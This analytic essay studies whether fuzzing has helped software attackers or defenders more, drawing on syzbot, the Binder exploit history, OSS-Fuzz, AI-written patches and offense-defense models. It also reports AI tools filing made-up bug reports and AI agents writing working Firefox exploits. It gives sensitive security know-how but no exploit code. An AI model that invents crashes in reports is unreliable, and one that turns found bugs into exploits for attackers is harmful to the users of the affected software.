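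A high-risk bug is not necessarily exploitable, because an attacker would still have to get around the kernel's other defences. Zou and colleagues turned only a few of the bugs into working attacks on the kernel's control flow. In slides for a later project, *SyzBridge*, Zou, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared the roughly 183 high-risk bugs with about five syzbot bugs that had real-world exploits. The count of exploited bugs can only include those whose exploits became public, so the true number may be higher.

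### The binder bug

One bug was probably exploited by commercial spyware, although nothing in its report indicated that it was dangerous. It was in Binder, the part of Android's kernel that lets apps communicate with one another. A program could register one of Binder's threads with epoll, a kernel facility that waits for events, and then signal to Binder that the thread had ended. Binder freed the thread's memory, but epoll kept a pointer to a queue inside it. Syzbot's public report included a test program that could trigger this use-after-free with only four system calls.

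Stone (2019), a researcher at Project Zero, reconstructed most of the history:

1. November 2017: syzbot reports the bug to the kernel's mailing lists.
2. February 2018: Developers fix it in Linux 4.14 and three versions of the Android kernel. Android leaves the fix out of its monthly security bulletin, so many phones already on sale never receive it, including Google's own Pixel and Pixel 2.
3. Late summer 2019: Google receives information that the spyware company NSO Group has an exploit for an unknown Android bug.
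4. 26 September 2019: Project Zero identifies the bug as the one from 2017 and tells Android about its security implications. It receives the number CVE-2019-2215.
5. 3 October 2019: Project Zero makes the bug public after 7 days instead of the usual 90, because it believes that attackers are using it.
6. 6 October 2019: Android adds the fix to its security bulletin, and updates for the affected Pixel phones are available from the next day.

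Project Zero never obtained a copy of the exploit, so Stone inferred its use from marketing material and technical details about what it could do. The exploit worked on the Pixel 1 and 2 but not the Pixel 3, it failed if the kernel had a certain check on linked lists switched on, and Linux had fixed the bug from version 4.14 without a CVE. Stone compared the Pixel 2's version of Binder with the Pixel 3's, and only one of about 25 changes matched every detail. That match is strong evidence that the exploit used this bug. The evidence that attackers used the exploit against real people is weaker, although the information included a claim that it had installed NSO's Pegasus spyware.

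It is also unclear whether the attackers or syzkaller found the bug first. Stone (2020), in *CVE-2019-2215*, considered it equally possible that the attackers found it before syzkaller did or that they found it by searching syzkaller's reports for bugs missing from Android's bulletins. The marketing material mentions the Pixel 3, so it must be from after October 2018, but the exploit may be older.

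A machine found the bug without human attention. Fixing it took about three months, and delivering the fix to the phones took another twenty. Android said that neither the original report nor the Linux patch had mentioned any security implications, so labelling the bug as a security problem might have helped. Stone's main recommendation, however, was that phone makers regularly adopt all of the kernel's fixes, because picking out the security-relevant ones is a huge job.

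### A dispute over who should fix the bugs

In July 2026, two kernel developers argued on the mailing list about whether to fix everything that syzbot finds. Handa (2026), in *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, complained that the community's interest in these bugs was declining and that maintainers tended to ignore patches for them. The share of bugs fixed is consistent with this complaint. By June 2021, developers had fixed 3,396 of the more than 4,000 bugs syzbot had reported, or at most 85%. The share is now about half, though the sources may count reports differently.

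Tso (2026) replied in the same thread that "not all bugs are worth fixing". In his view, anyone who asks a maintainer to fix a bug that neither the maintainer nor their employer cares about is shifting a burden onto them, and companies that want these bugs fixed should pay for the work. He also suggested using AI to filter out low-priority reports, propose patches, and write test programs that reproduce a bug reliably.

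Handa objected that a minor bug in one module can keep syzbot from discovering a critical bug in another, a problem that OSS-Fuzz has too. SyzScope's results are also evidence against a filter that relies on labels. A filter that ran an analysis like SyzScope's would do better, but someone would have to pay for up to eight hours of computing per bug. Tso's point about funding applies to both kinds of filter, because even a perfect one would leave bugs for someone to fix.

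### From false reports to too many valid ones

Language models have added reports to the same queue. syzbot now uses the models to write starting programs for the fuzzer. Nogikh and Wang report that these programs raised coverage of the kernel's USB code from 12% to 19% and have led to the discovery of more than 150 new bugs, each with a program that reproduces it.

Most of the new reports come from people who run AI tools on their own. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. He blamed duplicate reports from different people who were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He asked reporters to understand the bug and write a patch before sending a report.

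A central service such as OSS-Fuzz has less trouble with duplicates because one system receives all its crashes and can compare them. If a hundred people each run an agent at home, nobody can compare the results until they reach the maintainer. People who report to a private list cannot see each other's messages. The Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen quotes the maintainer of the network software HAProxy, who had also seen people report the same flaw on successive days. He thought it no longer made sense to keep such reports secret until a fix was ready.

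OpenSSL's team told Infosecurity in August 2026 that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. If each took four hours to handle, the monthly workload would rise from 36 hours to 280, or nearly two full-time jobs. Because the count includes enquiries, it is a poor guide to how many more bugs people are finding.

The change in quality is easiest to follow at curl, the data-transfer tool. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first struggled with false reports. He analyzes one in Stenberg (2026), *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, his slides for a talk in October. The report named a nonexistent function and included a debugging session and a crash that the model had made up. Fuzzers don't invent crashes, but a maintainer who receives a report like this one has to check whether the crash is real.

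On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports and stopped accepting reports through the HackerOne platform. It returned to HackerOne a month later but did not bring back the rewards. By April, Stenberg no longer considered false reports a problem. The number of reports had risen, and a higher share of them were real vulnerabilities than in 2024, according to Help Net Security.

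Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the change was mainly due to better tools, since many other projects had seen it too, including some that do not use HackerOne. Ending the rewards may also have discouraged people from sending in whatever a model produced. At curl, the tools improved and the rewards ended within a few months of each other, so its own numbers cannot show how much each contributed, but the experience of the other projects favours Stenberg's explanation.

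Valid reports take more work than false ones. Stenberg writes that each takes hours to days to assess, and that better reports take longer. Most of that time goes into understanding the issue and deciding whether an attacker could exploit it, because the tools are good at finding bugs but often wrong about their security relevance. Once he has confirmed a vulnerability, the fix is usually quick. The reports rarely include a patch, even though the tools can generate them.

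Stenberg quotes an extreme example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The example assumes that a person examines every finding. An oracle that automatically rejected most of the false ones would make the review much cheaper.

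Some researchers try to do more of the repair work themselves. Tan (2026) told kernel developers in the proposal *[RFC] VEGA* that his team's AI tool had found hundreds of valid bugs since February. The team didn't want to send them all to the mailing lists, so it trained student volunteers to write patches. They worked on fixes for more than 100 bugs, but too many still remained. Tan proposed a public dashboard like syzbot's, where each report would include a crash log, a program that reproduces the bug and a suggested patch. Bugs that might seriously affect security would go through the kernel's private process instead.

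Companies have also started to pay for some repairs, as Tso wanted. Infosecurity lists five projects that companies and foundations announced in mid-2026. Akrites, run by the Linux Foundation, is meant to give open-source projects a shared team for handling vulnerabilities. Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, fixes the versions of open-source packages that its customers use, which also addresses the delivery of fixes.

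### Patches from OSS-Fuzz and syzbot

In 2025, FFmpeg's developers had a public dispute with Google over bugs that Google had found with automated tools and reported without patches. Like Tso and Handa, they disagreed over the work that bug reports create, but this dispute was between one of the world's richest companies and a largely volunteer project.

In July 2026, Google began attaching patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports. When the service finds a memory-safety vulnerability in a C or C++ project, it passes the crash and the source code to CodeMender, an agent from Google DeepMind. Kilian and Ingram write that CodeMender investigates several possible causes in parallel before writing a patch. Google then checks in an isolated environment that the patch compiles, stops the crash, and passes the project's existing tests. During the current trial phase, a Google engineer also reviews each patch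 before the maintainers see it, and projects that do not accept AI-written code receive no patches.

syzbot has a similar system, which developed from work that Vyukov (2026) announced in *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server*. The agent first sends its patch to a separate mailing list, where reviewers can ask questions or request changes in ordinary language. If one of them approves the patch, it goes to the public lists under that person's name, so a human takes responsibility for it.

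By early August 2026, kernel maintainers had merged nine of these patches and approved four more, according to Nogikh. At 1,500 bugs a year, syzbot finds 13 in about three days. Nogikh calls the system a proof of concept and says many more patches were under review, but he doesn't say how many the agent had submitted. Kilian and Ingram give no acceptance rate for CodeMender either. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether automatic patches save maintainers more time than they take up.

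Writing the code may be the smaller part of fixing a bug. In Bai and Zhang's data, the median fix for a use-after-free bug in the kernel changed nine lines but took 48 days. Much of that time probably goes into finding the cause, reviewing the patch, or waiting for someone to start. Only 3.1% of the patches changed the function where the crash occurred, although most were in the same file as the crash.

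### Why a patch can stop the crash and still be wrong

A sanitizer can show that a bug exists but not that a patch is correct, because correctness is a claim about every input and about what the program should do. Suppose a program reserves 100 bytes for a name and crashes when it receives one of 150 bytes. The following patches would all stop the crash:

- One rejects names of exactly 150 bytes. A name of 151 bytes still overflows the buffer.
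- One cuts every name to 50 bytes. Nothing overflows, but the program now damages valid names. The project's tests will catch this only if one of them uses a long name.
- One rejects any name longer than 100 bytes. This is probably right, unless the program is supposed to accept longer names and the real mistake was the size of the buffer.

Further fuzzing would probably reveal the fault in the first patch but not the one in the second, because shortening a name is not a memory error. As with logic bugs, someone has to know what the program is for to choose between the third patch and a larger buffer.

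If a bug depends on timing, the crash may not recur in testing even when a patch has not fixed it. If a test program triggers a bug in only 10% of runs, an unpatched kernel will survive three runs in a row 73% of the time (0.9³). It takes 29 clean runs to reduce that chance to below 5%. According to Google's instructions for syzbot, it will also wrongly report that a patch works if a developer tests it on a version of the kernel where the bug does not reproduce anyway. Running the same test without the patch would reveal this.

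Human reviewers catch some of what these tests miss. Bai and Zhang studied 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs and found 1,099 whose patches went through more than one version. They attributed 25.4% of these cases to problems with correctness, 16.7% to race conditions and 16.5% to incomplete fixes, with some cases in several categories. The most common reason, at 27.4%, was a problem with the message describing the change, which does not affect how the code runs. The study leaves out bugs that nobody fixed, so it probably understates how often a first patch fails.

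Reviewers also missed a mistake in the 2018 patch for the Binder bug, which introduced another use-after-free, CVE-2020-0030. The new bug occurred if one part of a program told epoll to stop watching a Binder thread while another part was ending that thread. The original test program made its four calls in sequence, so it could not have triggered this race. syzkaller found the new bug the same month and developers fixed it, but Stone later discovered that this second fix had not reached phones already on sale either.

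## Whether fuzzing helped attackers or defenders more

Most good fuzzers are free, so attackers can run the same ones as a program's developers. If fuzzing helped defenders more, we would expect developers to remove more bugs before attackers find them, working exploits to cost more, and attackers to use fewer zero-days, or at least fewer of the kinds that fuzzers find easily. All of these are hard to measure, and exploit prices and the number of zero-days also depend on much besides fuzzing.

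### Five lines of Python

In March 2010, the security researcher Charlie Miller (not the Barton Miller of the 1989 study) presented the results of a deliberately simple experiment. He had fuzzed four common programs for three weeks each with a five-line Python script, according to MacDailyNews' *Dumb fuzzer to discuss 20 security issues in Apple’s PDF renderer* (2010), which quotes Forbes. Forbes wrote that the script changed one bit of a file at a time. A post on Dailydave, a security mailing list, describes a cruder method, in which the script picked a number between 1 and a tenth of the file's length and corrupted that many bytes in random places. Neither description mentions using code coverage to guide the fuzzing.

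Miller, Caballero and colleagues (2010) gave more detail on the crashes a few months later in *Crash analysis with BitBlaze*, a paper on software for analysing them. The table combines these figures with the number of exploitable bugs that Forbes reported.

| Program | Distinct crashes | Exploitable bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Preview | 220–280 | 20 |
| OpenOffice | about 70 | 3 or 4 |
| Adobe Reader | 30–40 | 3 or 4 |
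| Microsoft PowerPoint | not stated | 3 or 4 |

In *Pwn2Own winner tells Apple, Microsoft to find their own bugs* (Keizer 2010), Miller said he had expected to find nothing by fuzzing. He had three computers, while the companies had security teams and many machines running fuzzers. He refused to hand over the 20 flaws because he wanted the companies to find such bugs themselves. He also thought of keeping one or two for Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers break into current products for prizes. According to Threatpost's *Respect The Fuzzer*, all the winning exploits there used bugs that the winners had found by fuzzing.

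The same 20 bugs could therefore have gone to Apple, to a contest or to a criminal. Using the tool took little skill, and Charlie Miller told Krebs on Security (2012) that a beginner would probably be "80-90% as effective" as he was. Making sense of the results was harder. Miller and colleagues wrote that a complicated vulnerability can take at least a day to diagnose, and sometimes a week. At one day each, the roughly 250 crashes in Preview would have taken one person about a working year to diagnose.

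The researcher Ben Nagy fuzzed Microsoft Word and got about 200,000 crashes. He sorted them into 61 groups, of which 4 turned out to be critical vulnerabilities. He couldn't examine all 61 on his own, so he gave the crashes to Microsoft, which an attacker could hardly have done.

### Two thousand cores on Flash

A year later, Google ran a much larger campaign against Flash Player, Adobe's program for animations and video on web pages, which Google shipped with Chrome. *Fuzzing at scale* (2011) describes how Google downloaded 20 terabytes of Flash files from its index of the web. It then spent a week on 2,000 processor cores selecting about 20,000 files that together reached as much of Flash Player's code as the full collection. The same cores mutated these files for another three weeks.

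The fuzzer produced about 400 distinct crash signatures, which Adobe first sorted into 106 bugs. Many of these were still duplicates, and Adobe eventually made about 80 changes to the code. Adobe and Tavis Ormandy of Google had argued publicly over the difference between 400 and 80, according to Computerwoche's *Adobe admits Google fuzzing report led to 80 code changes*.

The campaign took about 1.3 million core-hours. At the 5 cents per core-hour implied by Team Atlanta's figures, this would cost around $67,000 today, which a government or an exploit broker could easily afford. The collection of files would have been harder to reproduce. One reader, who wrote "You guyz killed couple of my bugs" under the post, complained that Google's search engine would have blocked anyone else who tried to gather so many.

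Nobody checked how many of the crashes an attacker could have exploited. Adobe treated every crash as potentially exploitable and fixed it. A defender with access to the code can often fix crashes without checking whether they are exploitable, whereas an attacker has to find out which ones are useful and then write an exploit.

### Advantages on each side

Adobe could group the crashes so well because it had Flash's source code. Source code also lets a defender compile a program with AddressSanitizer. Defenders have these advantages mainly with closed software, because anyone can download the source code of the projects on OSS-Fuzz and build them with the same sanitizers.

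Defenders can fuzz code before they release it, whether it is open or closed source. Chromium Blog (2012) reported that ClusterFuzz closely followed Chrome's development builds and had detected 95 vulnerabilities since coming fully online. Chang and colleagues say OSS-Fuzz often catches regressions within hours. A regression caught that early may never reach users, and an attacker who finds it gains very little. Since about three quarters of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz finds are regressions, catching them early is probably the defenders' largest advantage. Arya and colleagues stress that this depends on fuzzing continuously, because a single campaign can't test code written afterward.

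A defender can also protect everyone who installs a single fix, while an attacker who finds a bug has to attack each victim separately. Adobe's 80 changes went out in one update, after which any exploit that relied on one of those bugs stopped working on every updated computer.

On the other hand, an attacker may need only one bug, while a defender has to find nearly all of them. Attackers can also keep using a bug after it is fixed, because old versions stay in use. The Binder bug, for example, remained exploitable on some phones for about twenty months after Linux had fixed it. Attackers can keep the bugs they find secret, but developers have to publish their fixes, and others can study a fix to work out what was wrong, as Hawkes did with libwebp.

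Attackers also have lower costs in one respect, because they don't have to repair anything and can stop after the first useful bug. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* sets out when fuzzing makes business sense for a software maker. The maker pays once for infrastructure, then for each round of fuzzing and for managing each bug. This mainly saves it the cost of responding to vulnerabilities later. A maker that follows this calculation may stop fuzzing sooner than is best for its users, because much of the damage from an attack falls on them.

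### The cost of the next bug

An attacker could use more machines to find bugs that the defender missed. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) examined how much this would help. They fuzzed nearly 300 open-source programs with AFL and LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, using over four years of processor time in total. They used a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, to measure vulnerabilities found as well as coverage.

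They simulated the additional machines by rescaling time. If a fuzzer found a bug after 64 minutes on one machine, they assumed that 64 machines would find it after one minute. This assumption is optimistic because it requires every machine to immediately receive every useful input that another has found.

With more machines, fuzzing found the same bugs proportionally faster. In the set of 25 programs, 512 machines would expose in under a minute the vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding new bugs at a steady rate required exponentially more machines, because each doubling exposed roughly the same number of additional vulnerabilities.

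Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model of fuzzing without feedback. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random input triggers bug i. The fuzzer misses the bug in all n inputs with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of bugs it finds is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over all the bugs in the program. Suppose the fuzzer runs a million inputs. It will almost certainly find a bug that one input in 10,000 triggers, but it has only a 1% chance of finding one that takes 100 million inputs on average. Running ten million inputs instead mainly adds bugs with a probability between one in a million and one in ten million. If every such range contains about the same number of bugs, every tenfold increase in inputs finds the same number of new ones.

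This holds only if there are many bugs and their chances of being found span many orders of magnitude. It would not hold if all the bugs were equally hard to find, or if only one were left. The coverage data also contain exceptions. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight did. For libxml2, coverage suddenly started to grow faster, and a three-month run showed that a second phase of steady growth had begun.

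### An attacker with ten times the machines

Böhme and Falk give an example in which a hundredfold increase in machines finds five new critical bugs. By their law, a tenfold increase would find 2.5. Now suppose a defender fuzzes a program for a month and fixes every bug this finds. An attacker then runs the same fuzzer on the repaired program for a month, with r times as many machines. Together they have run (1 + r) × n inputs. The bugs that only the attacker knows about are those that this total would find and the defender's n inputs did not:

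S((1 + r) × n) − S(n) = 2.5 × log₁₀(1 + r)

The last column of the table gives the chance that the attacker finds at least one such bug, assuming that finding one does not affect the chance of finding another.

| Attacker's machines | Expected new bugs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the defender's | 0.75 | 53% |
| 10 times as many | 2.6 | 93% |
| 100 times as many | 5.0 | 99% |

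An attacker with ten times the defender's machines could rediscover the bugs the defender found in three days instead of a month, but the defender has already fixed those. The attacker spends ten times as much as the defender and finds only about three and a half times as many new bugs as it would with equal resources, so in this sense the law favours defenders.

An attacker who needs only one bug has about a 50% chance of finding one with no more computing power than the defender. Böhme and Falk put the chance at about 15% or less for an attacker with twice the defender's machines, which seems too low given the rest of their example. The formula gives an average of 1.2 new bugs and a 70% chance of at least one.

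A long head start helps the defender. If the defender has fuzzed the same code for a year, an attacker who fuzzes it for a month on ten times as many machines runs 10/12 as many inputs as the defender has. The number of new bugs the attacker can expect to find falls from 2.6 to 0.66, and the chance of finding at least one falls to 48%. The defender has no such head start on code that the developers changed last week.

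This assumes that both sides use the same fuzzer and harness. Several practitioners whom Böhme and Falk consulted thought it made more sense to improve the fuzzer than to add machines, and one wrote that better mutations and feedback can cut the computing needed by orders of magnitude. Finding the NSS bug, for example, probably required only a better harness. The exponential rise in computing needed to find more bugs therefore protects a well-fuzzed program from attackers who simply have more computers, but does little to stop attackers with a better fuzzer or harness.

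### How often two people find the same bug

Suppose an attacker keeps 20 bugs secret, as Miller did with the flaws in Preview. Fixing 20 other bugs in the same program does not stop this attacker. Defenders can stop the attacker from using a secret bug only if they find it too and fix it, so the value of fixing bugs one by one depends largely on how often defenders find the same bugs as attackers.

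Two studies from 2017 gave quite different estimates of how often separate parties find the same vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the research organisation RAND, used more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group, covering 2002 to 2016. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile per year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, Chrome, Android and OpenSSL. It looked for bugs that several people had reported, and concluded that 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities have at least two independent discoverers within a year.

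At a constant 5.7% per year, the attacker with 20 secret bugs would still have about 15 after five years. At 17.5%, the middle of the higher range, about 8 would be left. The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to report a bug or keep it for its own use, but the attacker would still have plenty of bugs either way.

Both data sets have serious gaps. RAND's exploits came from a single group, which may have chosen bugs that others were unlikely to find. The 5.7% estimate also leaves out anyone who found the same bug and kept quiet. RAND also estimated that the average exploit survives for 6.9 years, which implies a loss of about 13% per year if the risk were constant. The 5.7% is therefore imprecise even for this group's exploits.

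Herr and colleagues' rediscovery rate depends on how carefully each project recorded duplicate reports. It may be too low, because people stop reporting a bug once developers have fixed it. It may also be too high for the bugs that matter most, since people who hunt for rewards often search the same popular programs with similar tools. Bugs that a skilled attacker keeps secret don't appear in the data unless someone else reports them.

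Neither study gives a separate rediscovery rate for bugs found by fuzzing, though that rate is probably higher. The Shape of Code (2023) discusses an experiment in which researchers ran eight fuzzers on JasPer, an image-processing program, more than 15,000 times in total. The runs exposed only 77 distinct mistakes, many of them repeatedly. Because the researchers fixed no bugs between runs, the experiment shows how similar the fuzzers' findings are, but not how often different people find the same bug in practice. Chang and colleagues mention one real case from the first months of OSS-Fuzz, when an outside researcher independently found a bug that OSS-Fuzz also found (CVE-2017-2801). The reader who lost bugs to Google's Flash campaign may be another case.

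If different fuzzers find mostly the same bugs, a defender who fuzzes first removes most of the bugs an attacker could find with an ordinary fuzzer. The defender is much less likely to remove bugs that an attacker found by carefully reading the code.

### Two models of the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that greater investment by both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. They discuss the discovery of software vulnerabilities as one example.

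As a simplification, suppose a program has 100 bugs and each side independently finds each bug with probability p. The defender fixes every bug it finds, so the attacker is left with 100 × p × (1 − p) usable bugs on average. If p is 1%, the attacker has about one usable bug. If better tools raise p to 50% for both sides, that number rises to 25. If p reaches 99%, it falls back to about one, because the defender has found nearly all the bugs.

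Fuzzing may never reach this last stage. In Böhme and Falk's model, if the attacker and defender have the same number of machines, the attacker finds 0.75 new bugs on average, however many machines they each have. If both sides buy ten times as many, the defender fixes more bugs, but the attacker can find rarer ones. Defenders gain an advantage only when the rarer bugs run out, or when they switch to a method that removes whole types of bug at once.

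*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that advances in vulnerability discovery could help attackers more than defenders. In its model of patching, deploying patches faster could matter more than automating the writing of patches or exploits. This fits the record of fuzzing in the Linux kernel, where finding bugs was rarely the slowest step. The simplified version of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument leaves out patching, since it assumes that a bug becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it.

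### Exploit prices, zero-days and lifetimes

Exploit prices have risen sharply. Around 2010, Miller thought the $5,000 prize for winning Pwn2Own was small compared with what a criminal could earn from an unknown vulnerability in a current browser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Behind Pwn2Own*. In 2019, the exploit broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. In 2024, its competitor Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a similar attack on iPhones. These are advertised maximums rather than recorded sales, and they cover complete attacks, which usually combine several bugs. Prices may have risen because bugs became scarcer, attacks now need more of them, or governments became willing to pay more.

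The number of zero-days known to have been used by attackers has not fallen. Google's Project Zero counted 25 in 2020 and 58 in 2021. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which counts more broadly, found roughly 60 to 100 in each year from 2021 to 2025, including 90 in 2025. These counts omit zero-days used only in undetected attacks. Project Zero attributed much of the jump in 2021 to better detection and to companies such as Apple disclosing more often that attackers were already using a bug.

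The types of bug are more informative. In 2021, 39 of the 58 zero-days (67%) were memory-corruption bugs, the kind that fuzzers and sanitizers are best at finding. This suggests that after five years of OSS-Fuzz, attackers were still finding enough of these bugs for their purposes. The libwebp exploit shows that they could still find one in 2023, even in a library that Google had fuzzed extensively.

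By 2024, the pattern had become more mixed. In *Hello 0-Days, My Old Friend* (2025), the Threat Intelligence Group counted 75 zero-days. Use of freed memory and command injection were among the most common types, with eight each. Zero-days fell from 17 to 11 in browsers and from 17 to 9 in mobile devices in a year. About 44% of the total affected business products, many of them security and network devices. We would expect roughly this pattern if fuzzing had made browsers and phones harder to attack. But a one-year change in such small numbers is weak evidence, and browsers and phones also have the best sandboxes, which could also explain the pattern.

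Data on how long vulnerabilities survive are hard to interpret too. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos et al., 2022) estimated that vulnerabilities in large open-source projects last about four years on average, ranging from about two in Chromium to about seven in OpenSSL. Vulnerabilities fixed in later years were also older on average. This could mean that bugs are surviving longer, or that fuzzers and other new tools are finally finding the oldest ones, since a bug enters the data only when someone fixes it.

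### Sandboxes, safer languages and better detection

Kaminsky and his colleagues (2011) tried to measure progress by fuzzing versions of Microsoft Office, OpenOffice and several PDF readers from 2003, 2007 and 2010. They collected 175,334 crashes, and the newer versions crashed much less often. Kaminsky warned that a lot could be wrong with the method, but the result suggests that an attacker with a simple fuzzer had a harder time in 2010 than in 2003.

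It does not show that this happened because developers had fuzzed their programs and fixed the bugs. Gallagher (2010), who worked on the security of Office, wrote that Office 2010 combined fuzzing with a check that files are valid and with Protected View, which opens documents in a sandbox. A check that rejects malformed files early can reduce the number of crashes without anyone fixing the faulty code behind it. Protected View does not change how many bugs a fuzzer finds, but it makes each of them less useful to an attacker.

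The Flash update of 2011 has the same problem, because it included a stronger sandbox around Flash in Chrome as well as the 80 or so code changes. If attacks on Flash had become less common afterwards, nobody could have told how much of the decline was due to fuzzing.

According to Google, memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, mainly because developers wrote more new code in languages such as Rust, which prevent most of these errors. Google also fuzzed Android during these years, but fuzzing plays no part in removing bugs that the language prevents. Better detection of attacks, by contrast, raises the number of known zero-days even if attackers use fewer of them.

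Fuzzing has probably helped defenders more where they fuzz new code continuously and deliver updates quickly. Chrome is the clearest example. By December 2019, ClusterFuzz had found over 8,000 security vulnerabilities in Chrome and other software, according to Black Hat Europe's *ClusterFuzz* (2019). Many of the bugs it catches never reach a release. The same free tools mainly help attackers when defenders don't fuzz their code or users don't receive the fixes.

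A better test would compare similar C libraries that run in the same sandbox, some fuzzed for years and others never fuzzed. But there are at most about a hundred known zero-days a year across all software, so most libraries would have none, and even a large effect of fuzzing would be hard to detect.

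## What carries over from fuzzers to learned agents

Nobody has measured well whether fuzzing helped attackers or defenders more, so we can't simply use its history to forecast the effect of learned agents such as Big Sleep. Comparing the two methods part by part is more useful. The table covers two fuzzing services, Team Atlanta's experiment with Java programs, and Mozilla's search of Firefox.

| | OSS-Fuzz | syzbot | Gondar | Agents on Firefox |
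|---|---|---|---|---|
| What generates candidates | Mutation guided by coverage | Mutation of system calls guided by coverage | Models that read code, plus mutation | Models that read code and write test cases |
| What confirms them | Sanitizers and crashes | Kernel sanitizers and assertions | Jazzer's detectors | Test cases that reproduce the failure |
| What people supply | Harnesses and fixes | Descriptions of system calls, and fixes | Harnesses and detectors | Choice of targets, the surrounding system, and fixes |
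| Who can run the search | Anyone; the fuzzers are free | Anyone; the fuzzer is free | Needs a commercial model | At first, only partners could use the strongest model |
| What limits repair | Maintainers' time | Maintainers' time and interest, and delivery to devices | Not tested | Engineers' time |

Fuzzers and learned agents differ most in how they generate candidates, but both confirm them in much the same way, with an input that anyone can run again.

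With learned agents, as with fuzzers, this oracle can raise no false alarms about bugs and still be a poor guide to vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and Carlini and colleagues write that all of them were real. But Mozilla issued only 22 CVEs for them and rated 14 of those high, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The other 90 or so bugs were not security problems.

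People are doing a smaller share of the work in both methods. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's computer emergency response team, is building a system in which a language model carries out a fuzzing campaign, from reading the documentation to reporting each crash. It says the model can often do this work better than a person, provided it follows a fixed procedure. A fuzzer may soon be one of the tools an agent uses, so some of the contrast in the table may not last.

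At Mozilla, people still had to build the system around the model. That system decides where to look, removes duplicates and tracks each bug until a fix ships. Mozilla thinks other projects could reuse the part that runs the model, but would have to build the rest around their own code and procedures. This work resembles joining OSS-Fuzz, although a small project can start with much less than Mozilla built.

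### What the forecasters expect

Anthropic bases its forecast for language models on the history of fuzzing. Carlini and colleagues write that people feared large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and that it did. Fuzzers later became a critical part of defence through projects like OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will also eventually benefit defenders more than attackers, because defenders can direct resources more efficiently and fix bugs before new code ships. In the short term, attackers could gain the most if AI companies release their models carelessly, and the transition "may be tumultuous regardless".

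This forecast has no date and no measure of who is ahead, so it would be hard to disprove. Carlini and colleagues also give no figures for how much fuzzing helped attackers. Their long-term argument, that defenders can catch regressions early, is sounder than the analogy, since this was probably the defenders' largest advantage with fuzzing too.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the bolder claim that defenders can eventually find every bug, because "the defects are finite". Its author is Bobby Holley, the chief technology officer of Firefox, according to the software developer Willison (2026). Holley argues that attackers benefit from bugs that skilled people can find by reading code but machines can't. An attacker can spend months of expensive human work finding one such bug, but a defender can't spend months on each of them. If machines could find everything that people can,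 finding bugs would become cheap for both sides and attackers would lose this advantage.

The bugs in NSS and libwebp were in this gap. But the argument requires agents to find nearly every individual bug that a person could find. Holley reports only that Mozilla has seen no category or complexity of bug that people can find but Mythos Preview can't. A model could find nine out of ten bugs in every category and still leave plenty for an attacker to use. Holley also assumes that people will be able to understand the code. In a footnote, he warns that AI-written software could make bugs more complex as fast as AI gets better at finding them.

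The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly (Schneier, 2026, in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). Holley focuses on discovery and says little about this condition, which Firefox meets better than most software.

Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities professionally, predicted in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (March 2026) that agents would transform exploit development within months. He expects Chrome, iOS and Android to cope, because they have money, experts and automatic updates. He is more worried about everything else, including routers, printers and hospital systems, which have been fairly safe mainly because the most skilled attackers preferred more valuable targets. Once agents provide that skill for almost nothing, attackers can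 target everything, and someone may have to patch each of these devices in person.

A reply probably written by Ptacek, in the online discussion of the essay, compares agents with fuzzers in more detail than the essay does. According to the reply, fuzzers caused a surge of new vulnerabilities, especially once institutions ran them on clusters and AFL's use of coverage became standard. The field then settled at a new baseline, and vulnerability research looked much the same as before. The reply gives two reasons why agents may be different. Fuzzers leave behind many unexamined crashes, whereas models will also produce working exploits. Models also find bugs in a way closer to analysing source code than to trying inputs and waiting for a crash.

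### Exploits

A fuzzer does no more than find a crash. Turning that crash into an exploit was slow, and mostly attackers had to do it, since defenders could fix the bug without an exploit.

Agents have made it much easier to turn a vulnerability into a working exploit. Anthropic took vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine and had the model try to write exploits for them in the JavaScript shell, which runs the engine without the rest of the browser. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. In 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, which is a large step towards a working exploit. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to work overnight on finding a way to run code on a remote machine,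 and had a complete exploit the next morning.

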